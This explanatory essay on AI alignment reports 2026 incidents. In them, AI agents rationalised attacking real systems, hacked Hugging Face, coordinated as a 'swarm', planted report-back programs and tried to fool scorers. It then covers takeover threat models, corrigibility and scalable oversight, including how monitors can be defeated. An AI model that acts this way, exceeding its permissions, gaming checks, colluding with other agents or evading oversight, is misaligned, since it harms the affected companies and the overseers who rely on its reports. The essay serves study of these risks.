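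One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Researchers also reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

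The other fault is recklessness, where a model continues its task even when this could hurt someone. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped as soon as it discovered its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

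In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that Claude had cooperated with other agents, tried to escape oversight or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In some runs, Claude tried to abandon the task.

### Two ways of teaching good conduct

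The companies had trained all these models to behave well. Pachocki thinks each of the two main methods has its own weakness.

The first method rewards good behavior during reinforcement learning. Pachocki says this works very well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered and how well the model generalizes to other situations.

In one strange exchange that METR describes, an agent considered sending a polite email to the owner of some private data to ask for access. It worried that this might count as manipulating a person, so it asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email for that reason, and the agent obeyed, but the hacking continued. A person who objected to such an email would surely object to hacking too, but the agents' scruples barely restrained them from it.

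OpenAI later found further evidence of brittleness. In the same test, a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That is good news for ChatGPT users, but it also means that the good behaviour depended heavily on a setup that an agent may not have.

The second method uses what the model learned from human text to give it a decent character, as the persona theory recommends. Pachocki objects that such a character may not withstand enough training on very hard objectives. A model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn motivated reasoning, adjusting those thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent incidents with another company's model.

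Mythos 5 fits his description well. It kept rationalizing that nobody could be harmed, rather than saying that it no longer cared about harming people. Anthropic had seen a milder case in Claude Fable 5, which described price-fixing as unethical and then rationalized doing it in a simulated business.

It is less clear whether the pressure of hard training caused this. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its records of reinforcement learning. If the tasks had directly rewarded such reasoning, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. The company couldn't identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training to the reinforcement learning reduced the problem, so one kind of training may partly correct character flaws that appear during another.

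### Goals that people can recognise

In November 2025, before any of these incidents became public, Carlsmith observed that models had already deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but mostly for reasons people could easily recognise. This counts against the most alarming reading of AI misconduct. The models were trying to be helpful or prevent harm, playing a familiar sort of character, or finishing a task. In some cases they may have come to value power or survival for its own sake, after learning how useful these are for almost any goal. Carlsmith had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for the sake of something truly strange, though he warned that this could change quickly.

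He also complained that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. We should count both when judging the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe as the four it reported. That is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but less reassuring about what a model will do when they happen.

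The motives in these incidents mostly fit Carlsmith's observation. They resemble those of a student who steals the marking scheme, a contractor who ignores a warning sign to finish on time, or a recruit who goes along with his unit. Neither METR nor Anthropic describes an agent that broke into a computer for a purpose people would struggle to name.

The agents' sense of proportion is less familiar. Few students would break into a company to learn how an exam is marked when they already had the right answer. The agents also worked for an examiner who didn't exist, and some seem to have treated a message board only a few days old as an authority that could demand sacrifices. Carlsmith still seems right about which goals models pursue, but knowing that a model has a familiar goal gives us little idea of how far it will go to achieve it.

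### Too far, or somewhere else?

The essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. It adds that a model with such a goal would want to succeed at the present task, to repeat whatever had helped it succeed before, and to gain abilities that make success more likely in general. This would explain why two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure and login details with no definite use in mind. Any agent with a goal can use more resources, as instrumental convergence predicts.

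"Taking the task too far" describes Claude's case well. The models were trying to solve the exercise they had been given, but they ignored limits a decent person would have respected.

It fits the OpenAI agents less well. Their task was to exploit a particular weakness, but many concluded that this was impossible and then tried to get a scorer to accept that they had done it. Nobody at OpenAI chose this new goal. It is very close to the original task, though, and training easily explains it, because OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model and that the training had then reinforced it.

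The agents' concern for one another is the best candidate for a goal their makers did not choose. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own results to gather information for the rest. One agent hesitated, then reminded itself, "We should obey collective." Others left programs behind that would report back after they had finished, when the information could no longer help them. OpenAI noticed that some agents had stopped considering their own tasks and were gathering access and information for what they called the "swarm".

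The agents' apparent loyalty may have less dramatic explanations. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own just before finishing because the program might have endangered its result. OpenAI also trains some models to work in teams, and it thinks the forbidden communication began when this training carried over to tasks that agents were supposed to do alone. If so, the loyalty was a case of goal misgeneralization, because cooperating had been the correct behavior where the models learned it, just as running to the right had been in CoinRun.

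Nobody knows what the agents would have done after reaching their goal. A large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The transcripts show that a goal could outlast the agent that started with it. The agent that set up the main message board was running low on its computing budget when a newcomer with the same impossible task appeared. The older agent passed on its notes, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. OpenAI found that agents often accepted goals from each other with little suspicion. One agent had paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent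 took this as permission and went ahead.

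## Must a smarter machine have human-like motives to be safe?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a familiar motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, expect a superintelligence to have much stranger motives and far more power to act on them. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally.

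Carlsmith replied that November, shortly before he joined Anthropic, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He agrees that AIs may well have strange motives, but he thinks such AIs can still follow instructions safely. By "human-like" motives he means motives made from human concepts, whether or not any human has them. A paper clip maximiser would count as human-like if it wanted what people call paper clips.

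### The argument for doom

Carlsmith takes the book's central argument to run roughly as follows:

1. Anything like today's training will give an AI a tangle of strange motives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour during training.
2. The world that such an AI wants most is one that people would find worthless.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world, and it would then turn the world into what it wants most.
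4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it will take over and leave no place for people.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) supports the first step by comparing training to taming a tiger. A tiger that has learned not to eat its keeper doesn't care whether he lives. It has only learned that certain actions bring certain results, and if he forgets to feed it, its hunger may prove stronger than its training. A slightly cleverer tiger wouldn't need to be hungry to attack, because it would realise that killing the keeper would get rid of the whip.

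The second step doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Almost any goal gives an AI a use for the air, water and sunlight that people need, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. Some economists' arguments suggest that a superintelligence would rather trade with people, since even a partner who is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI answers that people stopped needing horses for work once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* add that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem.

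To explain how AI could take over, MIRI suggests imagining at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people. They could fit almost 200 years of thought into a week, although waiting for experiments would slow them down. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

The argument must also explain why the AI would want the whole world rather than a small part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. Suppose it has 50 separate drives, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable. The chance that none is insatiable is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the AI has about a 92% chance of always wanting more. Carlsmith objects that training might instead produce an AI with a single strange aim, such as its own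 version of "reward", in which case this calculation would not apply.

### How a small mistake could ruin everything

Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values could still be worth almost nothing. He compares this to dialing a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

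Suppose an AI manages 100 units of a society's resources. People care equally about ten things, including health, friendship and music, and each of the ten gets 10 units. The AI cares about nine of them just as people do but doesn't care about music. If it can move only one unit, it takes that unit from music and divides it equally among the other nine. If it is powerful enough to move every unit, it does the same with all 10 of music's units.

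How much people lose depends on how the ten things combine. Their values might add up, with each equal to the square root of the resources it gets, so each extra unit adds less. The total is then 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6 at the start and 9 × √(100 ÷ 9) = 30 once music gets no resources. Or the values might multiply, in which case the total falls to zero if any one of them does.

| | Units for music | Total value if the ten things add up | Total value if they multiply |
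|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the AI acts** | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| **After a weak AI acts** | 9 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| **After a powerful AI acts** | 0 | 95% | 0% |

The weak AI and the powerful one have the same mistake in their values, but in the weak AI it does so little harm that people might never notice it. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why power matters by quoting Stuart Russell, who says that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones it ignores to extreme values. The powerful AI does this with music. They add that a superintelligence would face extreme options all the time, as most of the food in a modern supermarket would have been extreme to our ancestors.

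Whether the damage is 5% or total depends on which column is closer to the truth. Music seems to add to the other good things in life, so losing it would be sad but bearable. Consciousness seems more like a multiplier, because friendship and health would be worth little if nobody experienced anything. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* argued that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would destroy most of the future's expected value. Beings much less prone to boredom might find one perfect experience and replay it forever.

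The book's argument doesn't rely on near misses like these. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says current technology is too crude to get that close. He expects an AI to get some human values roughly right in the situations it was trained on, but to choose a world very far from anything its makers hoped for when it looks for the best possible one.

### An AI that rules and an AI that obeys

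Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that if an AI has slightly wrong long-term goals and pursues them as hard as it can, the result will be worthless. But he doesn't think people need to build an AI like that.

He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between **sovereign** and **corrigible** AI. A sovereign AI would want exactly what people would want if they could think everything through, so they could let it run the future even if they couldn't stop it. A corrigible AI may have imperfect goals, but it lets the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

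Suppose an AI runs a country's hospitals, and the health minister orders it to shut down at noon. A corrigible AI might warn the minister that patients could die, but it would shut down. A sovereign AI would keep running if it concluded that was better for the patients. This is fine if the AI's judgement is perfect, but if its judgement is slightly wrong, nobody can fix it. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect values would probably take over the world, because it could do more good in charge than by leaving quarrelling humans to run things, and he wants to avoid that kind of takeover too.

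A corrigible AI's safety depends mainly on what it refuses to do. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a person who won't lie. If what she is about to say is a lie, she doesn't say it. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies she tells, so she will refuse to lie today even if this means she will tell five lies next week. In the same way, an AI should follow its instructions now, even if this leads to its shutdown. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to stay switched on.

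These refusals don't have to depend on human concepts. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. If schmonesty allowed only lies that rhyme, a bank could still safely use the second AI, because its work there would rarely involve rhyming. People also disagree about what counts as a lie in unusual cases, but they still trust each other.

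Carlsmith thinks refusing bad actions is more like recognising cats in photographs than like drawing the most cat-like picture possible. A program with a slightly wrong idea of a cat can still recognise nearly every cat. But if it searched every possible image for the best match to that idea, it might produce something no person would call a cat. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that wrong values lead to disaster when an AI searches for the best possible world. Carlsmith says their conclusion depends on showing that a slightly wrong set of refusals leads to disaster, and that nobody has made an equally good case for this.

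### What would make an AI go rogue?

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith names four factors that affect whether an AI will try to seize power:

- **Satisfaction** is how good the AI finds its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Ambition** is how much it wants the power it could gain.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, such as lying or stealing.
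- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would then have to live under a false name in another country. Carlsmith doesn't assign numbers to the four factors, but a simple way to combine them is

value of going rogue = chance of success × ambition − inhibition − chance of failure × failure aversion

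She steals only if this is greater than her satisfaction with her job. Suppose her satisfaction is 10, her ambition is 100, her inhibition is 20 and her failure aversion is 90. The theft is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 − 0.5 × 90 = −15 to her, so she goes back to work.

The table compares her with some AIs that are equally satisfied with their work and equally averse to failure.

| | Chance of success | Ambition | Inhibition | Value of going rogue | Value of staying |
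|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | 50% | 100 | 20 | −15 | 10 |
| **Powerful AI with many ways to take over** | 99% | 100 | 1 | 97 | 10 |
| **The same AI with little ambition** | 99% | 15 | 1 | 13 | 10 |
| **The same AI with little ambition and no route it finds acceptable** | 99% | 15 | 20 | −6 | 10 |

The second AI's inhibition falls to 1 because it has so many routes to power that it will have little objection to at least one of them. It also has little reason to fear failure, so even a mild wish for power is enough to make it go rogue. Carlsmith thinks the book assumes this situation. An insatiable drive among a weaker AI's many motives may not be enough to make it go rogue, because the other factors can outweigh that drive.

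Developers can therefore work on an AI's options as well as its motives. Societies do both when they put locks on doors and teach children that stealing is wrong. The last row of the table suggests that refusals could restrain even a very powerful AI, but only if the refusals cover every route and the AI isn't too ambitious. If its ambition were 100, that AI would value going rogue at 78 and would do it.

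### Lying in rhyme

An AI whose conscience allows rhyming lies is harmless at the bank only as long as it has no reason to tell them. A strong desire for money or power would give it one. Researchers call this the problem of the **nearest unblocked neighbour**. When developers forbid one harmful plan, an AI that still wants the result will look for the most similar plan they didn't forbid. OpenAI's agents did something like this in 2026, when they decided not to send a polite email because it might be manipulative, but kept hacking.

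Carlsmith takes the problem seriously but notes that human-like motives don't solve it. An AI with a perfectly human idea of honesty could still try to take over by honest means, perhaps by buying newspapers and funding election campaigns. He hopes developers can give an AI a general instruction to behave corrigibly instead of a long list of forbidden acts, and have other AIs look for gaps in the instructions. That would help with foreseeable loopholes, but the most important case is an AI that can find loopholes its developers can't.

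If a prohibition is too weak, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, but making it stronger creates other problems. An absolute prohibition may make the AI so cautious that it can hardly do anything. For example, an AI absolutely forbidden to mislead people might refuse to summarise a report, because any summary leaves something out. Carlsmith concludes that prohibitions need a limited weight, which someone then has to set correctly.

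Carlsmith admits that strange motives make an AI harder to predict. He compares the problem to image recognition. Someone can alter a photograph so that a program misidentifies it but a person wouldn't, which suggests that the program processes images in an alien way. Yet such programs are reliable enough to be useful, even on kinds of pictures they weren't trained on. He also thinks tests can reveal many strange motives. For example, offering contraceptives to early humans could have revealed that they didn't care about reproduction for its own sake.

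The comparison with image classifiers is limited because a classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog does little damage, and it doesn't fake good behaviour to pass tests. Carlsmith says that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than a classifier, and that his reply gives no extra reassurance about AIs that fake good behaviour.

The events of 2026 give mixed support to his position. He had hoped that refusals would hold in the dangerous situations that AIs actually meet, but only a few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' motives were familiar, which fits poorly with the first step of the book's argument. But their refusals still failed, even though no strange concepts were involved.

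### Do long tasks wear down refusals?

People want AIs that can spend years developing a medicine or running a company. MIRI argues that succeeding at such tasks is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because an AI that gives up at the first obstacle will never finish. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans when its opponent interferes, but it keeps playing to win. An AI that persists in getting a ball to the top of a hill will likewise treat a person in its way much as it treats a wall.

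In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that MIRI proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, and that it has proved hard even to define. They consider it "anti-natural" because a clever machine solves problems by finding ways around obstacles, and the same kind of thinking can get it around its developers' rules. They also compare retraining to a pill that would make you enjoy murder. You would refuse the pill because you object to murder now, even if you would enjoy it later. A corrigible AI would have to accept any retraining its developers chose.

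Carlsmith replies that few customers need an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. A company may want a plan for the next five years, while an AI that checks other AIs for suspicious behaviour may need to think only a few minutes ahead. Even on a long task, the AI might pursue an outcome only because it was instructed to, in which case it would pursue a different one if its instructions changed. He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because virtue requires it.

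Yudkowsky has also argued that a powerful agent's choices will tend to fit a single consistent goal, since inconsistent agents waste resources. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo and Oslo to Rome. She has a ticket to Rome and pays a euro to exchange it for Oslo, another to exchange Oslo for Paris, and a third to exchange Paris for Rome. She has spent three euros to get back the ticket she started with.

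Carlsmith doubts that this rules out a corrigible AI. A person who won't lie today, even to prevent five lies next week, doesn't have circular preferences. On each day she cares about not lying on that day, and the theorems behind Yudkowsky's argument don't require goals to stay the same over time. Even if her principle puts her at a disadvantage, the disadvantage may be small. Someone who wants to get ahead in life will usually gain more from a course in public speaking than from removing every inconsistency in their preferences.

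Carlsmith has a harder time with a more practical version of the objection. If an AI has to make money without breaking the law, then every chance to make money illegally puts its task in conflict with its restrictions. The better it is at the task, the more such chances it will find. Training can make this worse by rewarding successes that came from breaking a rule, as when OpenAI's training reinforced complex cheating. Carlsmith agrees that at least some useful AIs will have to pursue long-term outcomes, so they will have to keep refusing to break rules even when breaking them would help achieve those outcomes.

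### The clever slave

In 1960, Wiener described the same conflict in terms of slavery. He wrote that slavery is cruel and also contradicts itself, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him but also obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He thought that many clever Greek philosophers in ancient Rome must have ended up controlling their less intelligent owners.

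The Greek might have done this because he wanted things his master didn't, such as his freedom. An AI might not have such wishes. The Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, but training shapes an AI's wishes from the beginning and could make following instructions one of them. Carlsmith still worries that advanced minds may have a strong tendency to pursue their own aims. But he regards this as a general restatement of the concern that power is useful for almost any goal, which can be judged only by looking at how a particular AI works.

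A completely loyal Greek could also have ended up in control. Suppose the Roman asks him which of two sons should inherit the estate. The Greek knows the accounts and the sons far better than the Roman does, so whatever he chooses to mention may settle the matter. He doesn't have to lie or want power for this to happen, because his master can't judge the advice and can only accept or reject it. An AI's refusals do little to prevent this, because it shouldn't refuse to give honest advice.

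Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by requiring neither complete intelligence nor complete subservience. An AI could refuse a monstrous order and still let people switch it off. He wants to begin with AIs of intermediate ability, whose work people can still check, and use them to find better ways of shaping AI motives before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* casts doubt on this plan, arguing that if it is hard to get misaligned AIs to do useful work safely, research that relies on them is unlikely to be both safe and much faster than it is now.

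Wiener's remark is therefore still a problem for superintelligence, and Carlsmith comes close to agreeing. He thinks relying on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and says people should try very hard to avoid this. His reply gives good reasons to think strange motives don't guarantee disaster, but he never claims they are safe.

### People want power too

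Wiener's Greek slave had entirely human motives, and they gave his master good reason to watch him. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, an early statement of MIRI's research plans, noted that an artificial agent wouldn't automatically acquire a lust for power or a human sense of fairness or compassion. An AI with human-like motives might acquire the lust for power along with the fairness and compassion.

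A corrigible AI has to accept shutdown and retraining. This is also an unusual thing to ask of anything that resembles a person, since people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. Carlsmith notes that humans get along fairly well without being corrigible or having identical values. But no human has ever been able to overpower everyone else combined, and he doesn't think any of us deserves to be trusted with that much power.

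The argument that value is fragile also applies to people. If small differences in values become disastrous when someone pursues those values hard enough, one kind person's ideal world might be almost worthless to another. A benevolent dictator who saw no value in music could do the same damage as the AI that gave music no resources. Carlsmith thinks this should make us either less confident in the argument or more worried about powerful humans. Its defenders can reply that an AI may differ from us far more than we differ from each other, but by their argument a human ruler would still be dangerous, though less so than the AI.

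A human-like AI would at least be easier to understand, because people have long experience of ambition, envy and resentment and know some of the warning signs. But it would also be more likely to have those feelings, whereas a less human-like one might not mind being switched off.

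## Can people train and check a mind that out-thinks them?

Developers must train an AI to have whatever motives they want it to have, then check whether the training worked. Both tasks require someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. A primary school teacher can easily mark a page of sums, but if the same teacher had to mark doctoral theses in topology, they might reward neat diagrams instead of sound mathematics.

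### Good work and work that looks good

Training strengthens whatever the judge approves of. If the judge can't recognise bad work, training also strengthens bad work that looks good, as happened when people rewarded a system for holding its claw in front of a ball.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an AI that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the AI was answering questions about it honestly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI that carries out a whole social science research project. Even an expert would find the result very hard to judge, and an automatic check couldn't replace the expert because part of the assessment requires human judgement.

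Suppose an AI can either do a task honestly and admit when it fails, or fake a result. The judge approves all good work and any fake she doesn't detect. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Approval for honest attempts | Approval for fakes | What training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task** | 90% | 5% | Honest work |
| **Hard task** | 60% | 30% | Honest work |
| **Very hard task** | 30% | 60% | Faking |

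As the tasks get harder, honest attempts succeed less often and the judge misses more fakes, until faking earns more approval than honest work. The judge's records may not show this change. An AI that always uses whichever approach earns more approval gets 60% approval on both the hard and the very hard task, but on the very hard task all the approved work is fake.

Researchers use the term **scalable oversight** for any method meant to let judges supervise systems more capable than themselves.

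### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023 nobody could test how well people supervise a superhuman language model, because there were none. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, put a weak model in the place of the human and a stronger one in the place of the superhuman AI. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This supervisor then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong.
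2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

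If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, or half. A student that copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover nothing.

A student model can do better than the supervisor that labels all its training examples. A large model has already learned a good deal in pretraining about, say, how favourable and unfavourable film reviews differ, and the labels mainly show it which part of that learning to use. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, no simple rule reproduces them, and the student tends to learn the real difference between the two kinds of review. But if the supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student can learn to do that too. In early tests, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the supervisor's errors were harder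 to imitate.

The results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| **Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense** | Typically about half, when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 |
| **Chess puzzles** | Sometimes over 40% with a slightly weaker supervisor, but close to zero with the weakest ones |
| **Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer** | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

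The worst result was in predicting human preferences, and it is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train AI assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, raised the share recovered on the language tasks to nearly 80%. But this method reinforces the student's own answers, so it helps only if those answers are right. If a student had picked up a bad goal, training it to favor its own answers over the supervisor's could make things worse.

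The experiment may also have been too easy in two ways. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think, so they could learn to give the answer a human judge would give, even when they could produce the correct one. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small models. The tasks were also ones that people can do, and GPT-4's training text probably included similar questions and answers. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in training text, and might be harder to draw out.

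A more recent paper, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), proposes an easier task for the weak supervisor. The weak model criticises the strong model's answer but doesn't have to solve the problem or give a verdict. Similarly, a proofreader who could never write a novel can still notice that a character who died in chapter two is alive in chapter nine. Training on such criticisms improved strong models' performance on one test of following instructions and another of difficult science questions. However, the researchers first had to filter out poor criticisms, and a weak supervisor may be unable to identify which of its own criticisms are poor.

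### Two AIs and a judge

In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right.

A board game shows how this could help a weak judge. Suppose an AI claims that White can force a win within the next 20 turns, and that there are ten reasonable moves at each turn. The game can then continue in 10²⁰ ways, far too many for anyone to check. But if one AI plays White and an equally strong AI plays Black, the judge only has to look at the final board. If the claim is false and Black plays perfectly, White won't win.

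Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need longer than the age of the universe.

Most arguments don't have a clear winner, so debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A liar's story has to fit all the facts, because an honest opponent can refute it with one that doesn't fit. But a lie can take a few seconds to tell and an hour to refute. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent knows it is wrong but can't show the judge where.

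Even true statements can mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly verify a piece of evidence and still be influenced by how a debater framed it. For example, a patient may accept an operation when told that 90% of people survive it, but refuse the same operation when told that 10% die.

Some evidence supports the assumption about lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found out which side four models consistently took on 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had the models debate those questions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they seemed to believe. However, another AI that compared the arguments in pairs rated those against the models' beliefs as better written. When the models knew the judge's opinions, they tended to choose the judge's side over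 their own.

### Does debate help people find the truth?

A year later, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on human non-experts, asking them about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve.

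The comparison with a single adviser matters because most people consult one AI at a time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier experiments also found judges less accurate with one adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. People often chose the wrong answer because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

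Debate clearly helped, but judges were right only 57.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised the figure to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

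The results for AI judges were mixed. In one test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may have been due to chance. Such inconsistency is a problem for companies that want AI to do most of the judging because people are slow and expensive. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more encouraging. After debates about COVID-19, AI judges playing people with particular beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for real people. The two studies are compatible, because an AI judge can be more accurate than a person and still gain nothing from a debate.

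In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate does help AI judges. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI (the critic) said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI (the judge) decided whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models they tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it.

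Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations. It is plausible, since people can also stop examining the evidence once an expert has spoken. The researchers also found that letting the AIs answer each other's points made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism provided almost all the benefit, so much of debate's value may come from getting a second opinion.

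Training AIs through debate is harder than using debate to check a finished answer, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe one 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less reward gaming than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Leading AI companies don't seem to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of one using a scalable oversight protocol, such as debate, in production.

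### How oversight scales with the gap

A method that works when the AI is slightly more capable than its judge may fail when it is far more capable. To measure this, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, borrowed the Elo system that chess players use to rate their strength. They had "guards" play against systems that were trying to defeat oversight, and gave each model a rating. A guard's chance of winning is

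chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

where the gap is how many points the opponent's rating in that game exceeds the guard's. With no gap, the guard wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points, it wins one game in eleven.

The researchers used four games. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers tried to work out which player was secretly killing them. In the other three, guards looked for a hidden flaw in a program, tried to stop an AI from escaping in a simulation, or judged a debate. From the results, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

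| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| **Debate** | 51.7% |
| **Mafia** | 13.5% |
| **Hidden flaws in programs** | 10.0% |
| **Simulated escape** | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight at all, even though it looks by far the best result. A more hopeful finding is that more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

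These estimates already assume that people use the best available strategy, which may be what Engels and colleagues call **nested scalable oversight**. People would use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that model to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose people want to oversee a system 1,200 points more capable than the model they trust. For simplicity, assume that each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and that the guard gets a 400-point bonus because guarding is easier than escaping. If people split the oversight into three equal steps, the system at each step is 400 points more capable than its guard. The bonus cancels this lead, so the guard has an even chance at each step.

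| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 1% |
| **3** | 50% | 13% |
| **6** | 76% | 19% |
| **12** | 85% | 14% |

Each smaller step is safer, but more steps give people more chances to fail. Six steps work best in this example, and oversight still fails about four times in five. The odds would be much better if the guard had a larger advantage, so it makes sense to look for forms of oversight in which the guard's job is the easier one.

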